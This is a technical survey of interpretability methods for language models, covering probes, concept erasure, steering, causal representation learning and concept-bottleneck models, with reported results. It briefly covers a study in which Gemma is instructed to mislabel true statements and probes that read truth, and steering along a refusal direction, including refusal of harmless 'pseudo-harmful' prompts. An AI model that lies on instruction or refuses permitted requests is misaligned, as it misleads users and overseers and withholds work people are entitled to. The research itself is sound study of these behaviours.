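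The first-person result shows that the problem comes largely from the training sample, as in the restaurant example. In the original product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they liked the product or not. But when Klein chose training reviews in which the first person went with negative sentiment, the probes picked up that association. With balanced training texts, most of the systematic effect disappeared.

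Klein also tried choosing probes by their performance on texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree. The candidates included probes with the nuisance directions removed. For Qwen, this reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 for food and from 0.22 to 0.03 for gender, with almost no loss of accuracy. But someone has to identify and label the nuisance first. The edits were also imperfect, and two other language models rated 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong.

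### Removing a concept to see what breaks

Klein's experiments concern what a score responds to in the text, and leave open whether the model uses the direction. One way to find out is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it relied on. For a direction *w* of length 1, the removal is:

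h_new = h − (w·h) w

They trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. But removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a finding that the model doesn't use a property applies only to the computation after the point of removal.

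Any damage to the activations might lower performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Because the procedure might also have removed some correlated property, they gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained its final step, and checked whether its performance recovered.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three grammatical properties. They compared repeated projection, the original method, with newer ones such as LEACE. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any removal, and these are the accuracies afterwards:

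| What they removed | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, by repeated projection | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| The property, by LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, repeated projection used 779 and 765 projections on activations that have only 768 coordinates. Removing random directions did even more damage, so we can't infer anything about grammar from the collapse in performance. With LEACE, which removed at most 45 directions, BERT lost 23 points without fine parts of speech but only 7 without grammatical relations, and removing random directions had almost no effect in either case. The comparison with random directions is a fairly weak test, because a few random directions carry little of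 the variation in an activation.

### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE rests on a theorem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, considered linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, a family that includes the usual cross-entropy. They proved that such a classifier can learn nothing useful about a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To erase a concept, it is therefore enough to make the means equal, and they derived the formula that does so with the smallest average change to the activations:

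h_new = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations. The matrix W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE needs no iterative training. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for repeated projection.

Even with this guarantee, the activations can still carry information about the concept, as the 20 restaurant reviews show. Erasing service removes the direction (1, 0.8). The activations then lie on a line, and a review's position on it depends only on food − 0.8 × service. Of the ten reviews with good service, nine are at 0.2 and one is at −0.8. Of the ten with bad service, nine are at 0 and one is at 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.1, so a logistic probe would learn nothing. But a cut-off at 0.1 sorts 18 of the 20 reviews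 correctly, and a non-linear classifier could sort them all. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, that a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal. A model that still works after linear erasure may therefore still be using the concept.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several LLaMA and Pythia models. In LLaMA-30B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.62. They took this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to trust. Three of the four Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common they are. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model that bad, so some of the increase probably came from later layers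 receiving activations unlike any in training.

### Concepts a probe can read but the model doesn't use

More recent experiments on other models have also found directions from which a concept can be read but which have little effect on the model's output. Balanced brackets make a clean test because researchers can compute the nesting depth exactly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read depth and distance even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover an item's category in all four language models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found had only a weak influence on word predictions.

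Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to label factual statements incorrectly as "True" or "False", and used an SAE to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, then ranked them again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

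Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. This comparison favoured the first group, because the researchers had picked its features partly for their influence on the output. On statements they had not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The removal also did not make the model honest. On one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False".

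### Steering gives a handle on behaviour

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α suppresses the concept. If adding a refusal direction makes the model decline harmless requests, the researcher can use that direction to influence the model's behaviour.

Showing that steering along *v* works is a weaker finding than showing that the model itself computes with a variable stored along *v*. A one-dimensional DAS swap also adds a multiple of a vector, but the source sentence determines the multiple, and the algorithm predicts a particular answer. In steering, the researcher tries several values of the multiplier α, some possibly far outside the normal range, and usually predicts only that the concept will become more prominent.

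A vector can pass that test even if the model never uses it to represent the concept. Near the last layer, for example, a vector that makes "sorry" and "cannot" more likely would produce refusals whether or not the model had represented the request as harmful. Steering can also change concepts other than the intended one. Adding (1, 0.8) to a review's activation, for instance, would change both the service and food concepts.

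A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether Gemma reproduces a pattern in how people take risks after gains and losses. A linear readout identified the relevant condition, but steering failed. The model may not use the readout's direction, or steering along it may work only at other strengths, at other token positions or in other texts.

### Three factors behind a successful push

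Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same direction can succeed in one text and fail in another. Let *p* be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let *r* be a list with 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. For refusal, "cannot" and "won't" would each have a 1. The total probability of the tokens marked 1 measures how strongly the model expresses the concept.

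A small step along *v* changes the logit of every token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Write these changes as Jv, where the matrix J holds the rates of change. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, so the change in the concept's total probability is approximately:

Σ p_t r_t ((Jv)_t − average of Jv)

The sum runs over all tokens *t*, and the average weights each token by its probability. This is the covariance of *r* and Jv, and a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

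change in expression ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, which is how much the step changes the output in any way. The second factor is responsiveness. Because *r* contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where *q* is the total probability that the concept's tokens already have. This is 0.5 when *q* is 50%, about 0.1 when *q* is 1%, and 0.01 when *q* is 0.01%, so a small step can do little to promote a concept that doesn't fit the current sentence. The third factor is alignment, which is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others.

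To test the account, they took 50 concepts and 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", and had GPT-4.1-mini complete the openings with and without each concept. From these texts they computed difference-of-means directions and logistic probes at five depths in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's texts but in none of the neutral ones. This criterion is rough because an ordinary word might be missing from a few hundred neutral sentences by chance.

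They then steered the models with the difference-of-means directions in 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Steering worked well only when all three were high. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction suppressed that concept.

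For tiny steps, the algebra guarantees that a small factor gives a small product. The experiment showed that this pattern also holds for steps of a practical size. The product also predicted where to steer. When Shafran and Geva steered only a quarter of the token positions, choosing those with the highest product beat choosing at random in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

One example shows why the steering position matters. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the aim is to make the model say "green". The final token has over three times the capacity of earlier tokens, but the direction for green has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green", seven tokens earlier, has a predicted effect 3.2 times as large as steering at the final token.

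The account also helps explain why probes often steer badly. Most of a model's sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the dimensions, but a probe can also rely on the others, where changes have less effect on the model. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 high-capacity directions, the median steering score rose by between 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The steering score, based on the AxBench benchmark, combined fluency with expression of the concept. However, the improved probes often did only about as well as the plain difference of means.

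### Concepts that need more than one dimension

All of these methods assign a concept a single direction, which is often too few. If a concept has C categories, the differences between their means can span up to C − 1 dimensions. Wang and colleagues therefore represent part of speech by a subspace of that size, which they extract from a probe's weights. The need for more dimensions comes mostly from the number of labels, so a two-category concept such as "noun or not" might still need only one direction.

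Truth is a more informative case because it has only two values. Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose probe Tiwari and colleagues later examined, found that it needed two directions. One tracked truth in general, while the other separated true from false statements but reversed for negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". A researcher who used only affirmative statements could easily find a mixture of the two directions and get wrong answers on negated statements. Erasure would not reveal the problem, because LEACE removes at most one direction for any two-valued concept, however many the model uses.

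Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase a concept's expression in each text, and found that it varied between texts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. The model might represent the concept differently in each text, or it might represent it the same way but have later layers that turn it into words differently. Their measure cannot distinguish between these explanations because it is based on the effect on the output.

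## Can concepts be recovered without labels?

A probe needs labelled texts, and DAS needs an algorithm proposed in advance, so both can find only what a person thought to look for. An SAE needs neither, but its training doesn't guarantee that its features match the concepts behind the text. Causal representation learning (CRL) is the study of when such a guarantee is possible.

CRL assumes that hidden variables *c* produce the observed data *x* through an unknown function *g*:

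x = g(c)

The aim is to recover *c* from *x* by inverting *g*. For a restaurant review, *c* might include the writer's sentiment and the formality of the language, and *g* would be the process that turns these into words. Joshi and colleagues call such variables causal because a person can imagine changing one of them, for instance by making the same review more formal. In interpretability, the researcher looks for a function that maps a model's activations to *c*.

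Much of CRL deals with other kinds of data. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give an example from genetics, in which *x* is the activity of many genes and *c* is a smaller number of biological processes. They distinguish between recovering the variables and recovering the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which. Recovering the graph is harder. It requires at least one intervention on every hidden variable even when *g* is linear, according to a 2023 result they cite. Most of the methods for language models are designed to recover only the variables.

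### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose that activations have just two numbers, sentiment *s* and formality *f*. An autoencoder's encoder could output *s* and *f* themselves as its coordinates. It could also rotate them by 45°:

u = (s + f) / √2

v = (f − s) / √2

The decoder can undo this exactly, with s = (u − v)/√2 and f = (u + v)/√2, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. But the new coordinates don't match the concepts. If someone rewrites a review to raise its sentiment by 1, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71. If a researcher adds 1 to u, sentiment and formality both rise by 0.71.

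Joshi and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any invertible function, not just rotations. If the function is inserted after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder, the two cancel, so the coordinates change without affecting the reconstruction loss. More data or a better optimiser therefore cannot determine which coordinates are correct.

Looking at how the coordinates are distributed does not always help either. If *s* and *f* are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then so do *u* and *v*. When independent variables are not normally distributed and are mixed linearly, a classical method called independent component analysis can recover their axes. Moran and Aragam explain that independence is not enough when *g* can be any non-linear function.

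The ambiguity gets worse if the same concept can produce different activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which a signal is on in half of all texts. One explanation is that half the texts have a concept that always turns it on, and the other half have a concept that never does. Another is that three quarters of the texts have a concept that turns it on two times out of three, and the remaining quarter have a concept that never does. The signal is on half the time under both explanations. But when it is off, we know which concept is present under the first explanation, while under the second the two concepts are equally likely.

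### How pairs of texts fix the axes

Pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts can remove the ambiguity. The table shows three kinds of change in the two-concept example.

| Change from one text to the other | Change in (s, f) | Change in (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| More positive | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| More formal | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| More positive and more formal | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

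Suppose the data contain pairs that differ only in sentiment and pairs that differ only in formality. Each pair differs in one coordinate under *s* and *f*, but in two under *u* and *v*. A method that minimizes the number of coordinates that change will therefore select *s* and *f* over *u* and *v*. It could also select a 90° rotation of *s* and *f*, but this is harmless because it only swaps the two concepts and reverses the sign of one.

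If sentiment and formality always rise together by the same amount, the same rule gives the wrong answer. The difference within each pair can then be described as a change in both *s* and *f* or as a change in *u* alone, so the method will treat "positive and formal" as a single concept. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that no method of this kind can separate sentiment from topic if every pair changes both.

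An SAE also uses sparsity, but it applies the penalty to each text instead of to the difference between two texts. This rules out many rotations but can favor the wrong features. For example, a review that is both positive and formal might have activation (1, 1). Separate features for sentiment and formality would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation with strength 1.41. An SAE with room for a third feature can therefore lower its loss by adding one for "positive and formal", and its sentiment feature will then be inactive for positive reviews that are also formal.

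SAEs can also split one concept across several features. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 finding that an SAE could represent "Einstein" as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These features are easy to understand, but a researcher who wanted to intervene on the Einstein concept would have to change all three together.

### What counts as recovering a concept

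Even an identifiable method recovers variables only up to a stated set of changes. The solutions that remain possible form an equivalence class. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines the blockwise and component-wise classes in the table below, and Joshi and colleagues propose which class each task requires.

| Equivalence class | What each learned coordinate can be | What it is enough for |
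|---|---|---|
| Affine | A weighted sum of all the concepts, plus a constant | Linear classification |
| Blockwise | A mixture of concepts from one group | Steering within a group of related concepts |
| Component-wise | A single concept, possibly on a distorted scale | Editing individual pieces of knowledge |
| Permutation and scaling | A single concept multiplied by a constant | All of these, and a fixed steering vector for each concept |

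Affine recovery is enough for a linear classifier because the classifier can undo the mixing. For example, it can use (u − v)/√2 in place of *s* without losing information. But a researcher who steers the model by adding to one coordinate changes every concept mixed into it.

The order and scale of the concepts remain unknown. Doubling every value of a concept and halving the length of its direction vector gives the same activations, so the data can't determine the scale. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that for linear mixtures, recovery up to permutation and scaling is the best possible result without further assumptions.

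A unique answer may still be hard to understand. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. Its components are well defined but often have no clear meaning. "Meaningful" has no formal definition, so a person still has to decide whether to give a recovered variable a name such as "formality".

### Two ways to score the result

If the true concepts are known, researchers can use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well a method recovered them. They pair each concept with a different learned coordinate, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation. That average is the MCC, and it equals 1 when the method recovers the concepts perfectly up to permutation and scaling.

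A representation can have a seemingly high MCC even when it mixes concepts heavily. If *s* and *f* are independent and have equal variance, *u* and *v* both have a correlation of 0.71 with each concept. The 45° rotation therefore scores 0.71, even though it mixes the two concepts as much as a rotation can.

The DCI scores measure three properties separately. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate captures at most one concept. Completeness is high if each concept is captured by a single coordinate. Informativeness measures how much the coordinates together reveal about the concepts. The 45° rotation scores 1 for informativeness and 0 for the other two, so DCI exposes a problem that is easy to miss in the MCC.

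### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about pairs into a method. One example is the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only the opinion, colour and texture change. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts changed, or how many.

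For each pair, it subtracts one text's activation from the other's to get a difference δ. Anything the texts share cancels out, so the method has to account only for the concepts that vary within pairs. A linear encoder *r* turns δ into a list of concept changes, and a linear decoder *q* rebuilds δ from the list. (Both can also add a constant.) Training solves this problem:

minimise the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

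subject to: average number of nonzero entries in r(δ) ≤ β

Gradient descent can't work directly with a count of nonzero entries, so in practice the constraint uses the sum of their absolute values.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different combinations of concept changes give different activation changes. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.
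3. The concept changes in the data span every possible direction of change.
4. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

The second part of the last assumption matters because it breaks a tie between two possible sets of axes. Suppose the three kinds of change in the table above are equally common and always have the sizes shown. Axes for "sentiment" and "positive and formal" would then need four nonzero changes to explain the three kinds, the same number as axes for "sentiment" and "formality". If sentiment and formality instead rise together in varying proportions, a single axis can no longer cover the pairs in which both change, and the tie disappears.

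Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that under the first three assumptions, accurate reconstruction recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. Adding the fourth assumption and the sparsity constraint, with β set to the true average number of changes, leaves only permutation and scaling undetermined, because any further mixing would increase the average number of nonzero entries and break the constraint. Each column of the decoder then gives a steering vector for one concept.

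The method was tested on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table compares its MCC with those of a linear probe trained on concept labels and GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
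| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was largest for correlated concepts, where the theory predicts that pairs help most. The method even beat the probe on these concepts, perhaps because probes tend to mix them, while pairs in which only one concept changes help to separate them. However, these pairs came from simple word lists that the researchers designed to vary in known ways.

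The results on more natural text are much weaker. For refusal, the sparse shift autoencoder and GemmaScope scored almost the same. For biographies, the autoencoder's score had a margin of ±0.21, wider than its lead. The probe scored 0.90 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy, so both concepts were linearly readable from the activations, but no single coordinate of the autoencoder captured either nearly as well.

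One likely reason is that the trained models don't match the theorem. The proof requires exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, but nobody knows that number for real text, so the researchers used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions. When they increased the number of coordinates beyond the number of varying concepts, MCC dropped substantially, although steering became more accurate. They don't claim a general advantage over SAEs, and they describe their empirical evidence as preliminary.

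### Causal differentiating concepts

Goyal and colleagues use differences in the model's behaviour instead of pairs of texts. In their main example, a prompt contains a short biography and asks whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose the model usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For jobs in between, such as accountants and lecturers, it is more likely to answer yes if the person is a man. The probability of "yes" then falls into four groups:

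| Behaviour | Occupation | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of "yes" | High-income | Either |
| Fairly high | Medium-income | Man |
| Fairly low | Medium-income | Woman |
| Lowest | Low-income | Either |

Changing the gender in a biography is enough to move it from "fairly high" to "fairly low", but changing the occupation alone would not do this. Goyal and colleagues call gender the causal differentiating concept for these two behaviours. For the highest and lowest groups, the concept is occupation.

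The method needs a behaviour label for each prompt, which can come from grouping the model's own output probabilities. It doesn't need labels for gender or occupation. It makes two assumptions:

1. The log-odds between any two behaviours are a linear function of the concepts.
2. Every concept is the single differentiating concept for at least one pair of behaviours.

A small encoder on top of the model's final layer turns each activation into a short list of coordinates ẑ. Training combines two losses. The first rewards coordinates from which a linear classifier can predict the behaviour:

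prediction loss = −Σ log p(behaviour of text i | ẑ_i)

The second applies to each pair of behaviours, *k* and *l*. The method guesses a shift δ_kl that is nonzero in only one coordinate, then samples texts *i* with behaviour *k* and texts *j* with behaviour *l*:

shift loss = smallest value of ‖ẑ_j − ẑ_i − δ_kl‖² among the sampled texts

Taking the smallest value is important because most biographies of male and female accountants differ in many other ways. This way, the loss requires only that some pair of texts be related by the shift. A further constraint makes the shifts cover every coordinate, so the method can't explain everything with one concept.

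Goyal and colleagues prove that the prediction loss alone recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation. Adding the shift loss recovers them up to permutation and scaling, for the same reason that single-concept changes fixed the axes for sentiment and formality.

On synthetic data with two concepts and a complicated mixing function, an ordinary autoencoder scored 1.0 for informativeness, 0.0 for disentanglement and 0.67 for MCC. These scores are close to what the 45° rotation would give. The new method raised disentanglement to 0.90 and MCC to 0.92.

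The test on language models used real biographies, but the researchers simulated the yes-or-no behaviour from the known gender and occupation labels. This gave them a correct answer to compare with. These are the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Reconstruction and behaviour prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
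| SAE, two features that best predict behaviour | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Causal differentiating concepts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Training only to predict behaviour made the coordinates informative, but they stayed almost completely mixed until the shift loss was added. This comparison supports the theory better than the comparison with SAEs does because, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the SAEs were not trained on the behaviour. To get the best result from the SAEs, they also used the true labels to pick the most predictive feature for each concept from each layer's 32,000. The highest disentanglement was then 0.76, still below 0.86, and those two features had an informativeness of only 0.62.

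In a case study, Goyal and colleagues applied the method to Llama's real refusal behaviour. They collected harmful prompts, harmless prompts and "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which look harmful but are not. They grouped the prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse and trained the method with two coordinates. With the prediction loss alone, the three kinds of prompt formed clusters that differed along both coordinates. When they added the shift loss, the differences lined up with the axes, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic.

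There is no ground truth here, so nobody can calculate an MCC. The alignment is also weak evidence because the shift loss trains the coordinates to separate behaviours along single axes. The names "harmfulness" and "topic" come from looking at where each kind of prompt ended up. The prompts also came from different datasets, so an axis could reflect another difference between the datasets, such as writing style.

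### Does next-token prediction already recover concepts?

The two methods above add an extra training step to find the concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* asks how much a language model's ordinary training does by itself. The paper assumes that discrete concepts *c*, which may depend on each other in any way, generate both the context *x* and the next token *y*. The true probability of a token is then:

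p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concept values. The language model calculates the same probability from its final activation h(x) and an output vector w_y for each token:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·w_y) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

If training has succeeded, the two probabilities are equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one token from the equation for another removes the sum over all tokens, leaving h(x)·(w_y − w_y′) on the model's side. With enough different tokens, these equations determine h(x). Under further conditions, the solution is approximately:

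h(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

The list in brackets contains the log-probability of every combination of concept values, and *A* and *b* are the same for all texts. The result would explain why probes and steering vectors work, because when two texts differ in a single two-valued concept, their activations differ by approximately a multiple of one direction.

To test this, the researchers used pairs that differed in one of 27 concepts. They compared the direction from each concept's pairs with the weights of a classifier trained on the same pairs. In the LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each direction matched its own classifier and was nearly perpendicular to the others, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern could appear even if the theory were wrong, because a classifier trained to separate pairs usually points roughly along the difference between them, and unrelated directions in a space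 with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, extended the result to individual concepts, so that the list contains the log-probability of each value of each concept separately. Their method, ConCA, tries to undo the mixing. Its architecture resembles an SAE, but the penalty is different because the targets are log-probabilities. A concept that is almost certainly present, with a probability of 0.99, has a log-probability of −0.01. One with a probability of 0.001 has a log-probability of −6.9. An ordinary sparsity penalty pushes values towards zero, which here would mean making every concept certain. ConCA instead penalises the probabilities themselves:

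loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·(sum of the estimated probabilities)

In practice, it replaces the exponential function that would turn log-probabilities into probabilities with a smoother function that is easier to train. The encoder also drops the step that sets negative values to zero, since log-probabilities are never positive.

Liu and colleagues compared ConCA with three kinds of SAE on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They measured how closely the learned features correlated with the estimates of supervised classifiers for the same 27 concepts. The correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and about 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of the eight tasks with unfamiliar kinds of text.

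The theorem shows that the activations are a linear mixture, but this leaves the rotation problem unsolved, so it doesn't establish that ConCA recovers the right concepts. Liu and colleagues recognise that many unmixings reproduce the same activations, and they add sparsity to choose between them. They warn, however, that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise. The test also uses supervised classifiers as its standard, so a feature could score well by sharing a classifier's mistakes.

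### Using the order of the text

Another source of information is how concepts follow one another. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that the activation at token *t* is a linear function of concepts z_t, and that these concepts depend on each other as follows:

z_t = B₁z_(t−1) + B₂z_(t−2) + … + Mz_t + noise

The *B* matrices describe how concepts at earlier tokens affect those at the current one. In legal text, for example, "appeals" makes a later "affirmed" more likely. *M* describes effects between concepts at the same token.

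Song and colleagues prove that concepts can be recovered up to permutation and scaling under three main conditions. Every combination of concept values must be possible, the influence of earlier concepts must vary enough, and the network of connections must be sparse. If connected concepts also have different causes at earlier tokens, the data determine the causal graph as well. The training loss penalizes reconstruction error, the size of the noise, and the number and strength of the connections.

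Restricting the model to linear relations makes it practical with more dimensions. In tests, one earlier CRL method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another could not go beyond 16. The linear model reached 1,024 dimensions on synthetic data, with an MCC of about 0.9.

They then trained it on activations from Pythia-160M, where it performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on a standard benchmark. The connections it learned included one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that often follow them, and others between parts of legal citations. For the legal pattern, the coefficient was about 20 times the standard deviation of all coefficients, compared with 0.5 times for a regression on SAE features. Part of this gap may come from the penalty on connections, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so reduces the standard deviation.

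The theorem also doesn't cover the main examples. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, but the researchers mostly used 3,072 concepts. A linear encoder can't recover 3,072 separate values from 768 numbers, so the guarantee applies only to their smallest version, with 768 concepts. The coefficients describe patterns in recorded activations, and no one intervened on "appeals" to see whether the "affirmed" feature changed.

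### Which assumptions can be checked on real text?

The easiest condition to check is that the tokens' output vectors are varied enough, which the theory of next-token prediction requires. These vectors are part of the model's weights, so anyone with the weights can test this directly. The same theory requires the context to determine the concepts almost completely, and there is no general way to test that without knowing what the concepts are. This second condition is doubtful for short texts, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* itself mentions that a writer's intent or tone may not show in the text.

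Researchers can test whether a model represents a concept linearly if they can already name that concept. Some concepts aren't represented linearly, such as weekdays, which models can arrange in a circle. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the final layer partly because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there, so their guarantee is harder to justify in the middle layers.

Sparse shift autoencoders also require the number of varying concepts to stay below the number of dimensions. Carefully written pairs of prompts plausibly meet this requirement. The researchers suggest that in practice one could pair any two prompts at random, but two unrelated passages may differ in a very large number of ways. One can test whether concepts change separately only if they have labels, for example by counting the pairs in which sentiment changes but formality doesn't.

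The assumption behind causal differentiating concepts is easier to test once someone has a hypothesis. In the income example, a researcher could edit only the gender in each biography and check whether the model's behaviour moves from one group to the next. But the researcher would first have to suspect that gender matters, and the method was meant to avoid relying on that kind of prior knowledge. Goyal and colleagues say the assumption is hard to verify for a given model or dataset.

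The temporal model requires every combination of concepts to be possible. This requirement fails if two concepts exclude each other, as "written in French" and "written in Japanese" usually do for a single word. Song and colleagues themselves list mutual exclusion among the relations that SAEs fail to represent.

These methods therefore still depend on human choices. Joshi and colleagues argue that supervision has moved from labelling individual texts to choosing which variation to include in the data. Researchers can check a method without labels by training it several times and comparing the results. If the runs disagree, the data and assumptions have not fixed the answer in practice. The answer could still be wrong even if every run agrees. For example, if sentiment and formality always change together in the training pairs, every run could find the same "positive and formal" concept.

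## Can a model be trained to keep its concepts readable?

The methods described so far search a trained model for concepts. Another approach is to choose the concepts first and train the model to use them. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, an image classifier with two parts. The first part scores the image for each concept on a fixed list, such as whether a bird has red wings. The second part predicts the answer from those scores. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

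*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) later applied the idea to a text classifier. Switching off the classifier's concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions in the test set from negative to positive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to generating text.

A general language model needs a much longer list of concepts, because almost any topic can come up. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

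### From text to concept scores to the next token

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with and a person can change, paired with a description for people. The description has a short label, a sentence of explanation and some characteristic words. A direction without a description doesn't count as a concept under this definition, and neither does a label that matches nothing in the model.

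Steerling-8B first runs the text through 32 ordinary layers. A concept module then splits the last activation, *h*, into three parts:

1. A small network reads *h* and gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each concept's vector by its score and adds up the results.
2. A second network does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels.
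3. The residual is whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the first two parts.

The model adds the three parts together and multiplies the sum by each token's output vector to get that token's logit. A named concept with score k_i and vector K_i therefore contributes this much to the logit of token *y*:

contribution = k_i × (K_i·W_y)

Here W_y is the output vector for *y*. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, h = (2.0, 1.5), and the output vector for "olive" is (1, 0.5). With one named and one unnamed concept, the logit might break down like this:

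| Part | Vector | Contribution to "olive" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mediterranean cuisine", 0.8 × (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |
| Unnamed concept, 0.5 × (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.45 |
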